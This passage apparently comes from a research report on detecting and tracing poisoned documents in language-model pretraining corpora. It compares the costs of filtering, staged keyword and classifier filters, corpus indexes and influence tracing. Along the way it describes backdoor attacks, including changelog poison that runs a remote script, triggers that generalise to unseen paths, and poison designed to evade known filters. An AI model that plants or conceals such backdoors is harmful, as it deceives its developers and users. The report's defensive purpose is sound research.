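| Influence estimate, 6.9-billion-parameter model | 50 | 25,000 |
| Review by a 70-billion-parameter model | 590 | 295,000 |
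| Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model, for comparison | 70 | 35,000 |

The $45 figure is based on the cost of cleaning Dolma 3, which was one dollar per 22 million documents. The embedding figure assumes an encoder about the size of the small classifier. The influence figure covers computing one gradient per document. Influence methods are of little use until the defender has a suspicious output to explain.

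The computation needed to review a document with a large model does not depend on the size of the model being trained. Review looks infeasible here because it would take over eight times as much computation as training, but it would take less than 2% of the training computation for the 5-trillion-parameter model in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation. The share would be higher if that model used only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do. By contrast, estimating a document's influence with the model being trained always takes about as much computation as training on the document.

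Filtering can take much longer in practice than the table suggests. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that their filter used 0.83% as many operations as training. But it ran on 80 processors for a day and a half, which is 2,880 processor-hours, or about 18% of the roughly 15,600 used for training. The filter probably spent some of that time loading documents and matching keywords.

### A staged filter for a known topic

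O'Brien and colleagues were not looking for poison. They wanted to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon, so that the trained model would know little about it. Their filter has two stages:

1. Search every document for 6,178 technical terms. Keep any document with fewer than two of them, which clears 91.58% of the web documents.
2. Give the rest to a small neural classifier, and remove those that score above a threshold.

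A large language model had extracted the terms from 15,231 papers that experts had marked as relevant. The classifier learned from 198,184 labelled documents, including about 60,000 web documents labelled by the large model. Having the large model label a sample and training a small classifier to imitate it costs less than running the large model on every document.

Filtered models scored 40% to 41% on a multiple-choice test of the unwanted knowledge, compared with 53% for an unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. The stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged (8.42% of the web documents), with no observed harm to unrelated abilities. This suggests that a developer could tolerate a false positive rate much higher than 0.1%, at least if the deleted documents were no more valuable than these.

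Unknown poison is harder to filter because the developer has no list of terms and no labelled examples. An attacker may also try to avoid detection, which biologists were not doing when they wrote their papers. Missed documents matter more too. The keyword search caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, and at that rate it would miss 20,000 out of a million documents on a topic. Those 20,000 might teach a model only a little about the topic, but 20,000 poisoned documents would be 80 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

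A developer can create examples of known attacks and train a classifier to detect them. This should work well for random text and for Hu and colleagues' less effective poison, which imitated chat transcripts. Their ordinary-looking changelogs would be harder to detect, but these all contained a command to run a script from the same web address. A filter could list addresses that appear in such commands across many unrelated documents, though the list would also include the addresses of popular software installers.

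### How far the tests fall short of real corpora

Researchers have tested poison filters on far less data than a pretraining corpus contains. The table gives the largest test of each of several methods, including some that require the user to specify what to look for.

| Method | What the defender must know | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts and model judges in *Phantom Transfer* | Nothing, or the attack itself | About 50,000 instruction examples |
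| TraceGuard | Nothing | 591,753 examples |
| DAO, which looks for isolated pictures | Nothing | 12 million captioned pictures |
| Chang and colleagues' influence estimates | An output to explain | 365 million documents |
| O'Brien and colleagues' staged filter | The topic | 410 million web documents |
| Xu and colleagues' text search | An exact string | 46 terabytes of text |

Dolma 3 still had 9.7 billion documents after deduplication, about 800 times as many as the 12 million pictures. TraceGuard and DAO were also built for captioned pictures, so neither would work on plain text without changes.

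A small test cannot show that a filter is accurate enough for a large corpus. For half of its flags to be correct in the example with 250 poisoned documents, a filter could wrongly flag only one clean document in 4 million. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would need to run it on about 12 million clean documents with no false alarms. A filter that raised no false alarms on 50,000 clean documents could still raise 60,000 in a billion.

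The published pipeline for Dolma 3 has no step aimed at poison. Other developers may have such filters and keep them private. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filtering methods confidential, because an attacker who understands them can design poison that evades them. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that a filter still catches them. This would let a developer estimate recall in a real corpus, but only for the kinds of poison they had thought of. Banerjee and Aarne list accurate filtering of trillion-token datasets as an open problem, and Souly and colleagues also call for more research on filtering.

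### Searching the corpus once a trigger is known

If someone discovers a trigger after a model is in use, finding the documents that contain it is much easier, because the developer can build an index of the corpus in advance. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a program can find them without reading the whole corpus.

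*Infini-gram* (2024) indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine, using 10 terabytes of storage. In *Infini-gram mini* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues used a compressed index less than half the size of the text. Indexing 46 terabytes took the equivalent of 50 days on one machine, and they estimate that all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. Counting the occurrences of a short phrase takes less than half a second. Retrieving a 3,000-byte passage takes up to 4.5 seconds, so a developer could collect 250 in under 20 minutes.

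Sometimes it is better to search for something other than the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' tests, file paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents set off the attack as well as those that did. A search for the path that caused a failure might therefore find nothing, while a search for the address of the attacker's script would find all the poisoned documents. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also finds phrases similar to the one entered, which helps if the attacker varied the wording. Its tests included a corpus of over a trillion tokens.

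Text search fails if the string is not in the corpus. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a language model trained on data that was less than 0.005% poisoned learned a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in its training text. The method was meant to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same idea.

Influence estimates do not depend on matching words. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied their method, TrackStar, to all 365 million documents in a corpus of 160 billion tokens, using a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar compresses each document's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and saves them, so later searches do not have to recompute the gradients. At two bytes per number, the saved gradients would take up about 48 terabytes for this corpus and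 1.3 petabytes for one the size of Dolma 3.

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on facts rather than poisoned documents. A keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce it. A developer tracing a backdoor without knowing its trigger string would need to find the passages that changed the model, even if they never mentioned the trigger.
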